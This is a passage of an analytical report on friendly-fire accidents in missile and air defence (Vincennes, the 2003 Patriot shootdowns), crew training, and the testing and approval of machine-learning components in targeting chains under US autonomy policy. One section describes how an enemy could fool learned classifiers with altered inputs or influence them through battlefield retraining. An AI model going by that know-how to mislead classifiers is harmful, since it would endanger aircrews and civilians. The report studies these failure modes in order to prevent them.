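The changes that lasted were mostly to equipment. Weapon Safe was an improvement because it let operators take a second look without the risk that a launcher would fire as soon as someone took it off standby. But crews still needed the expertise to use that second look well. Hawley helped design the reforms he is judging, so he is not neutral, but the Pentagon's chief weapons tester reached a similar view, reporting that the latest Patriot test required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

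The problem had not gone away by 2019. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and asked them to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias came second from last, at 3.0, but this score may understate the problem, since someone who trusts a computer too much may not realise it. The Army's technical specialists on Patriot worried about automation bias more than other soldiers did, although the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. The two problems are also connected, because operators who do not know how a system fails have little basis for doubting it.

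### Can good organisations prevent accidents?

In Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Scharre applied to the 2003 shootdowns, complexity and tight links between parts place conflicting demands on an organisation. In a complex system, small faults combine in unexpected ways, so the people closest to the equipment need freedom to respond. In a tightly linked system, faults spread quickly, so a central authority needs to impose a response. Perrow thought that a system with both features could not meet both needs. Vincennes fits this description well. A late departure, unusual weather, a badly set IFF display and a jammed gun were each manageable alone, but they combined within seven minutes.

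Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" are more hopeful. They point to the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which have good safety records despite complex and dangerous equipment. *Machine Failing* summarises their view that these organisations learn from small failures, respect expertise over rank, and shift authority between the centre and the front line as circumstances change. On Vincennes, the officer who suspected that the aircraft was an airliner was right, but nobody had to stop and check. A better-organised crew might have responded to his doubt by taking ten seconds to compare two readouts.

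The theories conflict less than they seem to. American and partner forces made about 7,500 interceptions in the 2026 war with Iran. If crews wrongly shot down a friendly or civilian aircraft once per 1,000 interceptions, we would expect 7 or 8 such mistakes, and at least one would be almost certain. If better organisation cut the rate to 1 in 100,000, the chance of any mistake would be about 7%. Perrow would still be right that an accident will happen eventually, but better organisation would have saved many lives.

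The evidence from carriers may not fully apply to air defence. A carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft every day and can learn from many small errors, while a Patriot crew in peacetime gets nearly all of that experience from exercises.

*Machine Failing* argues that both theories also begin too late, because they concentrate on what happens after a military starts using a system. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90% of safety-related decisions came at the concept stage. Developers often hear from operators only during final testing, when major changes are expensive. The Vincennes case supports this point, because the captain's large screen did not show altitude and crew discipline could not have fixed that. Crowe recommended studying whether to add it. Of the three explanations, bad design and weak organisation are more useful to act on because they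 lead to specific repairs. The idea of normal accidents is a good reason to limit the damage from whatever failure remains.

### Practices that a reviewer can check

A reviewer should start with the exercises. Some should include, without warning to the crew, a failed IFF set, a dropped data link or a wrong recommendation shown with high confidence. Hawley and Mares caution against simply replaying the faults of 2003, since the next failure will probably look different. Exercises also need to mix the wrong recommendations with many correct ones, or crews will learn to reject everything. The record should show the share of wrong recommendations the crew caught and the share of correct ones they rejected.

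A few successes are weak evidence that a crew can catch a system's wrong recommendations. To be 95% confident that the crew catches at least 90% of them, a reviewer would need to see it catch 29 in a row. One exercise cannot include that many realistic errors, so units need to combine results over months and restart the count when much of the crew changes.

A reviewer should next establish whether the people on watch have trained together in the positions they will hold. Vincennes deployed five days after receiving its orders and missed two exercises designed for the Gulf. Its captain also rearranged the air-defence team on the way, making his most experienced coordinator his adviser and giving the vacant post to an officer who had not finished qualifying. Crist concluded that this removed a second check on the reports reaching the captain. The Navy had still given the ship its highest readiness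 rating, so a reviewer should compare the watch list with the attendance records of recent exercises, name by name. The same comparison would also have exposed the problem on USS Gettysburg, which had spent little time working with its strike group.

When a crew member calls a halt, a fixed action should follow. For a possible aircraft, the captain's adviser might have to read its altitude and IFF code aloud from the console, wait five seconds and read them again. Flight 655 was climbing at about 30 feet per second, so the second reading would have been some 150 feet higher. If it had been descending as fast as the coordinator reported, the reading would have been more than 500 feet lower. The aircraft would have come about half a nautical mile closer during the wait. Five seconds could be too long to wait when facing a ballistic missile, so the rule should specify which kinds of track it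 covers. Reviewers can test the rule by having the captain insist on a wrong identification during an exercise, and timing how long it takes for a junior sailor to object and for someone to check.

Rest is easier to verify, because crews can keep records of it. The medical team that studied Vincennes listed fatigue, stress and the pressure of combat among the likely causes of the false altitude reports. Watch schedules should show how long each operator has been at the console, how much sleep they had beforehand and who can replace them. If a battery has only one qualified operator for a position, a schedule that looks adequate may fail when an attack lasts all night.

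## Adding machine learning to the decision chain

Armed forces that cannot put enough experts on watch hope machine learning will take over some of the experts' work. Machine-learning software can sort sensor readings, pass on warnings and draft plans much faster than a tired crew. But it fails differently from rule-based software, and a crew may be less likely to notice its failures.

### Fielded, tested and announced

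By late 2026, most of the publicly known uses involved handling information around the weapons:

| Task | Public example | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying objects | Tools that categorise possible targets in a US Air Force experiment | Tested |
| Fusing sensor data | Lattice, software from the company Anduril, in the Iran war | Fielded |
| Warning of threats | Software that sends intelligence to American cockpits | Fielded |
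| Proposing plans | Ukrainian planning aids | Fielded |
| Proposing plans | Tools for American battle managers | Tested |
| Guiding drones | Ukrainian drones that AI steers to a target | Fielded, though pilots fly most drones |
| Upgrading missile defence | Northrop Grumman with Camgian; BAE with Scale AI | Announced |

The Ukrainian examples come from *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), and the two company partnerships come from Peck. A partnership shows that companies expect demand for such products, but it is little evidence of whether the products work. None of these accounts describes a learned component that identifies targets or launches missiles inside Patriot or Aegis.

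A learned component is well suited to steering a cheap interceptor drone, which destroys an attacking drone by ramming it or exploding beside it. A pilot can fly the interceptor towards its target by video, but if the picture is delayed by 0.2 seconds, a target flying at 180 km/h is already 10 m from where the pilot sees it. Jamming may also cut the link. Software that recognises the target in the interceptor's camera image can steer the last few hundred metres without the link. A person has still chosen the target, so the main new risk is that the software switches to something else in view.

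### The Defense Innovation Unit's request

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, described what it wants from such software in a request that closed on 24 September 2026. The *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would combine radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. DIU says existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their models of enemy weapons current.

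The software must show results within 5 seconds of receiving data, and preferably within 2. In the earlier example of a 900 m/s missile, the ship had to launch within about 23 seconds of detection, and its fastest sequence took 20. A learned tool could add 2 seconds and still leave time for a shot, but not 5. DIU's software is aimed at threats that usually allow more time, but a ballistic missile at 2 km/s still covers 10 km in 5 seconds. Delays in the radar and the data link occur before the software receives the data, so they add to this time.

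DIU expects 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute in normal use and bursts of up to 5 gigabytes, at least 160 times as much. A large attack would probably cause such a burst. The request lists proof that the software can stay under 2 seconds at that peak as a way for a bidder to stand out, even though a crew would need the speed most at that point.

Every alert must carry a confidence score, and the software must show its reasoning and where its data came from. DIU wants the alerts to work in three arrangements: with an analyst handling each one, under a human supervisor, or in a fully automated process that passes them to another machine. The request sets no maximum error rate for any arrangement and no standard for the accuracy of the confidence scores. It gives extra credit for "significant" improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems. An error rate that is tolerable when an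 analyst checks every alert could be disastrous when a machine acts on the alerts, so a buyer should set a separate error limit for each arrangement.

### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. If the software scores 200 alerts at 90%, 180 of them should be correct. If only 140 are, the software is overconfident, because it is right 70% of the time at that score.

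Calibration is different from accuracy. If one track in a hundred is a missile, software that gives every track a 1% chance of being a missile is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a crew tell which track is the missile. A crew needs scores that separate missiles from aircraft and also match how often tracks with those scores turn out to be missiles.

The second requirement matters because the score may serve as *p*, the probability of an attacker, in the firing threshold. A commander who thinks a wrong shot is nine times as bad as a missed attack needs *p* to be at least 90% before firing. If the software reports 90% when the true figure is 70%, the expected harm is 2.7 from firing (0.3 × 9) and 0.7 from holding fire (0.7 × 1), where 1 is the harm of a missed attack.

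Engineers calibrate software by running it on examples whose identity they know and adjusting its scores to match the results. The adjustment can fail when conditions change. Suppose half the examples were missiles. A score of 90% then means that the evidence favours a missile by 9 to 1. In airspace where only one track in a hundred is a missile, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 99, a chance of about 8%. Engineers can correct this error if they know the new proportion of missiles, but during an attack that proportion may change within minutes.

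A new weapon causes a worse problem. Many classifiers give each known type of object a raw score, which loosely measures how well the object matches it, then convert the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two types, whose raw scores are *a* and *b*, the confidence in the first is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

The classifier's confidence depends only on the difference between the scores. An object that matches "light aircraft" well (a score of 10) and "cruise missile" less well (a score of 6) gets 98% for light aircraft. An object that matches neither (scores of 1 and −3) also gets 98%. A new type of drone may therefore get a confident label because it looks slightly more like an aircraft than a missile. Recalibrating on old examples cannot reveal this problem, because they don't include the new drone.

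Engineers can add a detector that flags objects unlike anything in the training data, but it will also flag some familiar ones. If one track in a hundred is a new type, and the detector flags 80% of new types and 5% of familiar ones, about 14% of the tracks it flags will be new types. That may be accurate enough to ask a person to check a track, but not to decide to fire on it.

Crews can also check the scores against results as an attack unfolds. If alerts scored at 90% are right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of three or more errors in five such alerts is less than 1%. A crew that sees that many errors should stop relying on the scores, but it can't count the errors until it finds out what the five objects were.

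### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published the most detailed results on people working with such tools. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of experiments with battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons across a region. Software teams watch them work, build a tool in about two weeks, and compare how people perform with and without it. After the first experiment, in summer 2025, the Air Force said AI had made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

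DASH 2 covered the choice of weapon for an already identified target. Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly 8 seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said not all of the AI's plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

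The Air Force's own account was more favourable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that the tools' accuracy was "on par with human performance". One tool produced valid recommendations 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

Checking the AI's plans takes up much of the time saved. If a person needs 2 minutes to check each plan and 70% are workable, they will check 1.4 plans on average to find a workable one, which takes about 3 minutes including the AI's 8 seconds. Staff took about 5 minutes per plan, so the AI still helps, but the gain is far below 400-fold. Extra plans are also of limited use. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. Reading each for just 10 seconds would take 50 minutes per problem.

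DASH 3, in September 2025, gave American, Canadian and British personnel harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied tools. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these results:

| | People without AI | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
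| Share of plans that were workable | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The 97% figure is for the best tool only, and the Air Force did not publish a figure for the others. Choosing the best tool after the event biases the comparison with human teams in favour of AI. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point.

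Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, added caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data and had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the briefing data beforehand so that its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

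Producing plans was also only one of 13 steps towards an order that forces can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent and nobody caught them, 67% of the final orders would be right. In May 2026 the Air Force began testing several steps together in an experiment called MASH, which linked three functions from different companies. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was continuing. A captain said that a week earlier his team had needed up to an hour for one task, and that it could now do five or six in that time. The team had had a week of practice, which may explain part of the gain.

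Accounts of MASH differ on the function most relevant to air defence. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools identified and categorised possible "entities". Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, instead describes that step as recommending actions against a target. Identifying an object and deciding what to do about it are very different tasks, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

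A later DASH added problems with no perfect answer and rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or workable plans. The published accounts of the series describe no test with live radar tracks, an enemy trying to fool the software, or the 9 to 15 seconds that a captain in the Red Sea had to decide. Organisers simulated weather by hand in 2025. DASH is good evidence that AI can quickly draft plans for staff with minutes to spare, but weak evidence about whether it can tell a missile from a returning jet.

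### Evidence from Iran and Ukraine

The strongest claim from combat comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command. He told a Senate committee in May 2026 that a small team in his command had built an AI tool on the first day of the Iran war. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that intelligence about Iranian threats was often Top Secret, and that people needed 20 to 30 minutes to turn it into something they could send to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. The tool converted the relevant parts to the lower Secret level and delivered them in 2 or 3 seconds, with people supervising instead of handling every message.

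Conley said he had data indicating that this "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. He did not publish the data, and he was praising his own command's work. The claim is plausible, since a pilot who learns about a missile battery 20 minutes late may already have flown over it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* repeats the claim from Conley's testimony, so it adds no independent support.

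Aircraft losses do not show whether the tool worked either. It was meant to protect MQ-9 Reapers, which are large, slow surveillance and attack drones, among other aircraft. Air Force Times (2026) reported 24 Reapers lost by late May. By August the count was at least 45, a quarter of the prewar fleet, according to officials cited in The Jerusalem Post. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some of them crashed after losing contact with their operators and were not shot down by Iran. These numbers are consistent with the tool having saved 20 aircraft or none. To measure its effect, the Air Force would have to compare losses per flying hour over similar areas for aircraft with and without the warnings.

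Even if Conley is right, his tool moved information that people and sensors had already gathered, and did not decide what to shoot. The same speed would help air defence crews. A newer Iranian ballistic missile reaches Israel in 12 minutes, so a warning that took 20 minutes would arrive too late, while one that took 3 seconds would leave almost the whole flight for preparation.

Stanley (2026) made a broader official claim, telling Congress in testimony on the Pentagon's AI strategy that the war was "proving the power and scope" of AI-enabled warfare and that the remaining question was how to expand its use. Much of the evidence concerns choosing targets to attack rather than defending against missiles. In the Washington Institute article, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, describes Palantir's Maven system, which combined intelligence to rank targets, with Anthropic's Claude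 as an extra reasoning layer. Lattice, which combined sensor data, is closer to air defence, but Brennan gives no error rate for it.

In Ukraine, the main public advocate is Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre. Tsvok told Hunder that he wants a single system to recommend decisions to human commanders at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. Tsvok, who is in charge of building the system, forecasts a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues. Ukraine's years of data on Russian missiles and drones should help train classifiers, but the older data would be a poorer guide if Russia changed its weapons and tactics.

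### How learned components fail

Testing a learned component shows how it handles the examples in the test, but gives less assurance about how it will handle unusual combinations between or beyond them. Its mistakes are also harder to fix. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown could identify the rules that were too broad. If a learned classifier had mislabelled the aircraft, investigators might not have been able to identify the condition that needed changing.

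An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Decoys have long fooled people and written rules, but researchers have shown that learned classifiers can also confidently give a different answer after tiny changes to an image that a person would hardly notice. Altering an image file is easier than altering the radar echo of a moving missile, so these results may overstate the danger in combat. Even so, an attacker can observe which objects the defence ignores, look for a pattern, and make its weapons fit that pattern. DIU gives extra credit for software that retrains automatically, which would help it learn new threats. But retraining on battlefield data also gives the enemy some influence over what the software learns.

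Errors can spread across a whole force when every unit runs the same model. Suppose ten batteries are watching one friendly aircraft and each has a 1% chance of calling it a missile:

| | At least one battery is wrong | All ten are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 9.6% | Practically never |
| Identical errors | 1% | 1% |

The average number of errors is the same, but a second opinion has no value if it repeats the same error. A crew that calls its neighbour will hear the same wrong answer and become more confident, much as the operators at three sites did before a Patriot shot down Nathan White's jet in 2003. Written rules cause this problem too if every battery has the same ones. Using models from several companies may help, though less if the companies trained them on the same data. The Air Force has built software that lets competing tools plug into one system.

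People may also not have time to examine a model's reasons. At 250 words a minute, a captain with 9 to 15 seconds could read about 40 to 60 words, with no time left for anything else. Even a fluent explanation might not describe the calculation that produced the label. DIU's requirement to show where data came from may be more useful than its requirement for transparent reasoning. A crew can quickly check "one radar, last reading 6 seconds ago, IFF untested" and use each of those facts to judge how far to trust the label.

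### The case for using them anyway

Rules and people also fail, so a learned component does not have to be perfect to be an improvement. Stassis (2026) takes the title *'Let the AI do it'* from Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, who compared machines with human operators in July 2026. Past incidents give the argument for machines some support. Hand-written rules mislabelled the Tornado, and the crew of Vincennes misread correct data. Fear could not have caused a classifier that compared Flight 655's altitude from one second to the next to report a descent.

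A fair comparison of written rules and a learned classifier measures their error rates under the same conditions, including unfamiliar ones. Suppose the rules mislabel 4 in 1,000 familiar tracks and 50 in 1,000 unfamiliar ones, while the classifier mislabels 1 and 200 respectively. The classifier makes fewer mistakes overall as long as less than about 2% of tracks are unfamiliar. It would therefore look clearly better in peacetime, when unfamiliar tracks are rare. In war, the enemy can raise that percentage by introducing a new weapon.

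### Advising, filtering or firing

How much damage a wrong answer does depends on where the learned component sits:

| Role | Result of a mistake | Chance to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the crew | The crew sees a bad label or plan | Good, if they have time and other evidence |
| Filters what the crew sees | A real threat disappears or two tracks merge | Poor, because the crew may not know anything is missing |
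| Triggers fire | The system shoots at the wrong object | Only between launch and impact |

The safest first role for a machine learning component is advising operators, though they may come to rely on it too much. This role suits planning, resupply and interceptor allocation when operators have minutes to decide. Against a fast missile, a crew may only have time to accept the advice, and the component is then close to triggering fire itself.

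Filtering can be more dangerous than advising. Suppose a filter removes 95% of false tracks and mistakenly removes 1% of real ones. It would clear up a crowded display, but if its errors are independent, it would have an 18% chance of hiding at least one missile in an attack by 20. A safer filter would dim doubtful tracks or move them down the list instead of deleting them, and would never hide a track heading for something the battery defends.

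When a system fires automatically, the rule for combining the learned component with the written rules matters as much as the component's accuracy. In the earlier example based on the 2003 war, written rules produced 41 false alarms and caught nearly all of nine missiles. Suppose a learned check can only block launches, and it stops 90% of the false alarms and 1% of the correct launches. False alarms fall to about 4, and the system misses an average of 0.09 more missiles. The check is worth having unless a missed attack is more than about 400 times as bad as a wrong shot. If the learned component could instead launch by itself, its own false alarms would add to the 41.

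A component that can only block shots may still block one at a new kind of missile, because its scores are least reliable for such targets. The system should therefore send blocked tracks to a person instead of dropping them, and display the time left to fire. When there is too little time for a person to review them, the commander has to decide beforehand which tracks the component may block. For example, the commander could let it block tracks moving at the speed of an aircraft, but not those moving faster than any aircraft can.

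## Testing and approving a system before it may fire

A commander deciding what a component may block or trigger needs to know how often it is wrong. Testers try to measure this before a battery is used in combat, but they can afford few live shots, the enemy may change its weapons after the tests end, and the conditions most likely to cause a mistake are rare.

### How many trials are enough

Live firings are the most realistic tests, but they are better for showing that the radar, computer and interceptor work together than for measuring how often they fail. As with the crew exercises, testers need to see 29 hits in a row to be 95% confident that an interceptor hits at least 90% of the time. Firing 29 THAAD interceptors, at about $15 million each, would cost about $435 million and use 30% of a year's production at the current rate. Even if an interceptor hits 97% of the time, the chance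 of 29 hits in a row is only 41%.

Measuring false alarms doesn't use up interceptors, but it takes far more trials. Let *f* be the chance that the system labels a friendly flight as an attacker. If flights are independent, the chance of no false alarms in *n* flights is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*fn*). That chance falls to 5% when *f* × *n* is about 3. After *n* flights without a false alarm, testers can therefore be 95% confident that *f* is below about 3/*n*.

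Showing that the rate is below 1 in 90,000, roughly what it would have taken to make 95% of alarms right in the 2003 war, takes about 270,000 clean trials. At the pace of allied flying in that war, this would be six and a half months of sorties. A few false alarms raise the requirement:

| False alarms seen | Flights needed to show a rate below 1 in 90,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 270,000 |
| 1 | 427,000 |
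| 2 | 567,000 |
| 3 | 698,000 |

A system that just meets the limit will almost always fail the clean test. A system needs a true rate of about 1 in 2.6 million to have a 90% chance of passing.

The rule also assumes that the test flights resemble those the battery will track in war. If 1% of the 270,000 flights were jets descending steeply towards the radar, the test included only 2,700 of the dangerous cases, enough to show only that the error rate for them is below about 1 in 900. Suppose the battery then deploys beside a return route where 8,200 of 41,000 monthly sorties descend that way. It could raise up to about nine false alarms a month despite having raised none in testing. Testers should therefore report results separately for each kind of flight and spend most of their effort on the hard ones.

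### Simulation, recordings and unarmed trials

A simulator can run hundreds of thousands of flights cheaply and create conditions that would be dangerous to arrange with real aircraft. Ten possible faults, such as a dead IFF set or a frozen data link, can combine in 1,024 ways, so running 3,000 flights under each combination takes about 3 million in total.

A simulated test without errors, however, sets an upper limit on the error rate only for simulated flights. If one real flight in 10,000 has a feature that the programmers left out, and that feature always causes a false alarm, the true rate is at least nine times the 1-in-90,000 limit. Patriot's training simulators, for example, did not include false tracks.

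Testers can replay radar data recorded in combat through new software to see what it would have done. These recordings contain real clutter and jamming, and pilots who did not follow a script. The 2026 war with Iran has made many more of them possible. But software controls where a phased-array radar points, so a recording covers only the places where the old software pointed it. The enemy in a recording also can't react to the new software, and some of the recorded objects may never have been identified.

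Tests on recordings can also overstate how well a machine-learning component performs. If developers randomly split the tracks from one attack between training and testing, they test the software on the same weapons, from the same night, that it learned from. They should reserve whole attacks for testing, preferably including the most recent ones.

In an unarmed trial, the new software runs beside a working battery's software and receives the same live data, but has no connection to the launchers. It logs every track it would have fired at. If ten batteries near different airports each watched 500 different flights a day, they would record 270,000 flights in 54 days. Most would be easy cases, such as airliners on published routes with working transponders. Testers can make them harder by withholding the IFF replies from the software. They would still see few or no real attackers, and they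 would not learn how a frightened crew would use the software's advice.

*Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article on software and military accidents, cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defence systems need vastly different software settings for field tests and real use. Good test results may therefore be a poor guide to how a system will perform with the settings a crew will use. Test data can also be dangerous if they reach a live system. In 1979, according to *Machine Failing*, training data contributed to a false warning of a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began measures to retaliate.

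The methods are most useful in sequence. If the software nearly labels a descending jet as a missile during an unarmed trial, testers can rebuild that flight in a simulator and vary its speed, angle and IFF replies thousands of times. They can then ask a pilot to fly the worst version past a real radar. These tests still won't include an enemy's next weapon, so someone has to keep comparing the test conditions with what crews meet in combat.

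### Retesting after an update

A weapon's software changes throughout its life, and each change weakens the evidence from earlier tests. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires the armed services to keep collecting data after the first operational tests and to check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, oversees the standards for this work and can order more tests.

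The directive focuses on a system's operating states, meaning the combinations of settings it can be in, and on how the system moves between them. Every new or revised state gets its own tests, and a change in the possible moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

Patriot shows why tests should cover the moves between a system's states as well as the states themselves. A simplified version with two modes (semi-automatic and automatic) and two launcher settings (standby and ready) has four states and 12 possible moves between them. Adding a third launcher setting, such as the Weapon Safe setting that the Army added later, makes six states and 30 moves. When a Patriot killed Nathan White in 2003, the dangerous step was moving launchers from standby to ready in automatic mode while a target was waiting. Testing each state separately might not have revealed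 the problem.

The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a system's autonomy algorithms using new data. Fast updates matter when an enemy introduces a new missile, but they conflict with the need for long trials. If every update restarted the count of recorded flights, a battery network that needed 54 days to record 270,000 flights could never finish testing a weekly update before the next one replaced it.

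Engineers can reduce the conflict by replaying the same recorded flights through the old and new versions. If the versions disagree on only 40 of 270,000 tracks, people can examine all 40. This comparison is especially important for a learned component, because retraining it on one new drone can change its output for unrelated aircraft. A small edit to hand-written rules can also affect other parts of the system, as Skeel's account of the clock fault at Dhahran suggests.

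### When the problem starts before testing

Ding argues that many accidents begin years before a weapon reaches its final tests. The American military has usually bought software in a "waterfall" sequence. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and operators try it near the end. According to *Machine Failing*, this leads to accidents in three ways:

- Operators get confusing controls and displays, even though the software meets its written requirements.
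- Developers miss dangers that they would have found if they had known how crews would really use the system.
- Operators report a known danger when fixing it has become too expensive or too slow.

Hawley, the Army psychologist, illustrated Ding's argument with an early Patriot control panel. "An insect could land on it even and change the settings," he recalled. User tests had revealed the problem, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded the panel anyway.

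Ding applies the argument to four cases. USS Vincennes fits the first pathway well, since its large screens did not show altitude. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit the third, because tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. The fourth case is a success: Ding finds that Kessel Run, an Air Force software effort that worked with users to make repeated small improvements, reduced safety risks during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

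The cases support Ding's claim that acquisition matters, but they don't show how much of the danger it explains. Better software development would not have loaded the missing IFF codes into the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, or delivered the battery's communications equipment on time. Three of the cases are accidents, so they cannot show how often waterfall projects produce safe systems. Kabul is also a weak guide to software that fires weapons, because staff may be able to work around a bad update to an airlift planning tool for a day, while an interceptor launched by mistake may hit within seconds.

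Frequent updates also carry risk because each one can introduce a new error. Ding accepts that even closely involved users cannot foresee every situation. The argument is therefore best used to show operators the system earlier, not to reduce the final tests. Before anyone writes the software, a buyer could have experienced crews use a mock display in a scenario where a returning jet sends no IFF reply, the data link is frozen, and they have 15 seconds to decide whether to fire. Adding an altitude readout or separating two switches costs very little at that stage.

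Contractors and officials have reasons to resist change. *Machine Failing* points out that the largest contractors hold profitable contracts based on the old process, and that senior procurement officials spent their careers working within it.

### The American rules in late 2026

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11), President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the 2023 directive and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide to the rules.

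The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. A weapon still counts if a person can stop it, so Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis's Auto-Special doctrine fit the definition. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each shot.

Three senior officials must approve the design of an autonomous weapon outside the listed exceptions before formal development. The same officials must approve the weapon again before fielding, except that the acquisition chief replaces the research chief. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement, that the weapon keeps to the intended time and area, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also check the test results, the training and the plan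 for monitoring changes. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need".

The directive gives no number for an acceptable rate of wrong shots. Its standard is that the probability of unintended engagements must fall to "acceptable levels". According to the directive, this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. A single number would be hard to defend, since the right limit depends on the threat and the traffic. But a programme could set separate limits for airliners, returning jets and other important cases, and use the rule of 3/*n* to calculate how much testing each limit requires.

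In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

The 2026 memorandum promotes faster adoption. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that it reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Gallego also warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after a serious incident, which gives an enemy a reason to provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. This danger is plausible in air defence because batteries are often stationed on allied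 territory and defend airspace that allied jets also use.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has also moved to speed up purchases of counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's historically lengthy approvals. Faster approval could help units get cheap interceptors and save Patriots for ballistic missiles, but these benefits would not justify shortening trials near friendly traffic.

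NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and reduce human input. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons. If those rules became law, a future defence secretary would find them harder to change than a directive.

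### The exception for local defence

Supervised systems that qualify for the exception for time-critical or saturation attacks skip the senior review, but they still need testing and legal review, and officials must document why the exception applies. The directive limits the exception to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. A crewed aircraft is equipment, so the exception seems to cover weapons that can fire the kind of shot that killed the Tornado's crew.

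Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, defends the exception in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He argues that existing checks are enough for a type of weapon that armed forces have used for decades. His main example is Phalanx, the Navy's last-resort gun, in service since 1980. A person normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when there are too many threats to handle. There is also a practical reason for the exception, since a ship waiting for approval of an urgent fix may be attacked by the new missile the fix is meant to counter.

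Phalanx is a favourable example, however, because it fires at close range, where a track heading for the ship is more likely to be a threat. Patriot reaches much farther into airspace that friendly aircraft use, and it killed friendly aircrew in 2003. The exception also depends on an operator who can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. White's aircraft was destroyed less than 10 seconds after he reported the interceptors, so an operator who is formally able to intervene may not have time to do so.

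The exception also depends on the weapon's intended use, not its technology. If engineers replaced Patriot's hand-written classification rules with a learned model, the system could remain exempt as long as it was still intended for one of the listed uses. But if an autonomous weapon has passed the senior review, a substantial change to its algorithms can trigger a new one.

A further exception, for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, is harder to justify. It does not require the attack to be time-critical, and the vehicle or vessel under attack has no crew to save. Holding fire to check a doubtful track would often be worth the risk of losing a drone boat, even an expensive one.

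A narrower rule could keep the exception for established systems but require senior review when a learned component becomes able to trigger fire. Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist based on existing rules. If so, doing it once for such a major change should not be very burdensome. Urgent fixes could still use the waiver.

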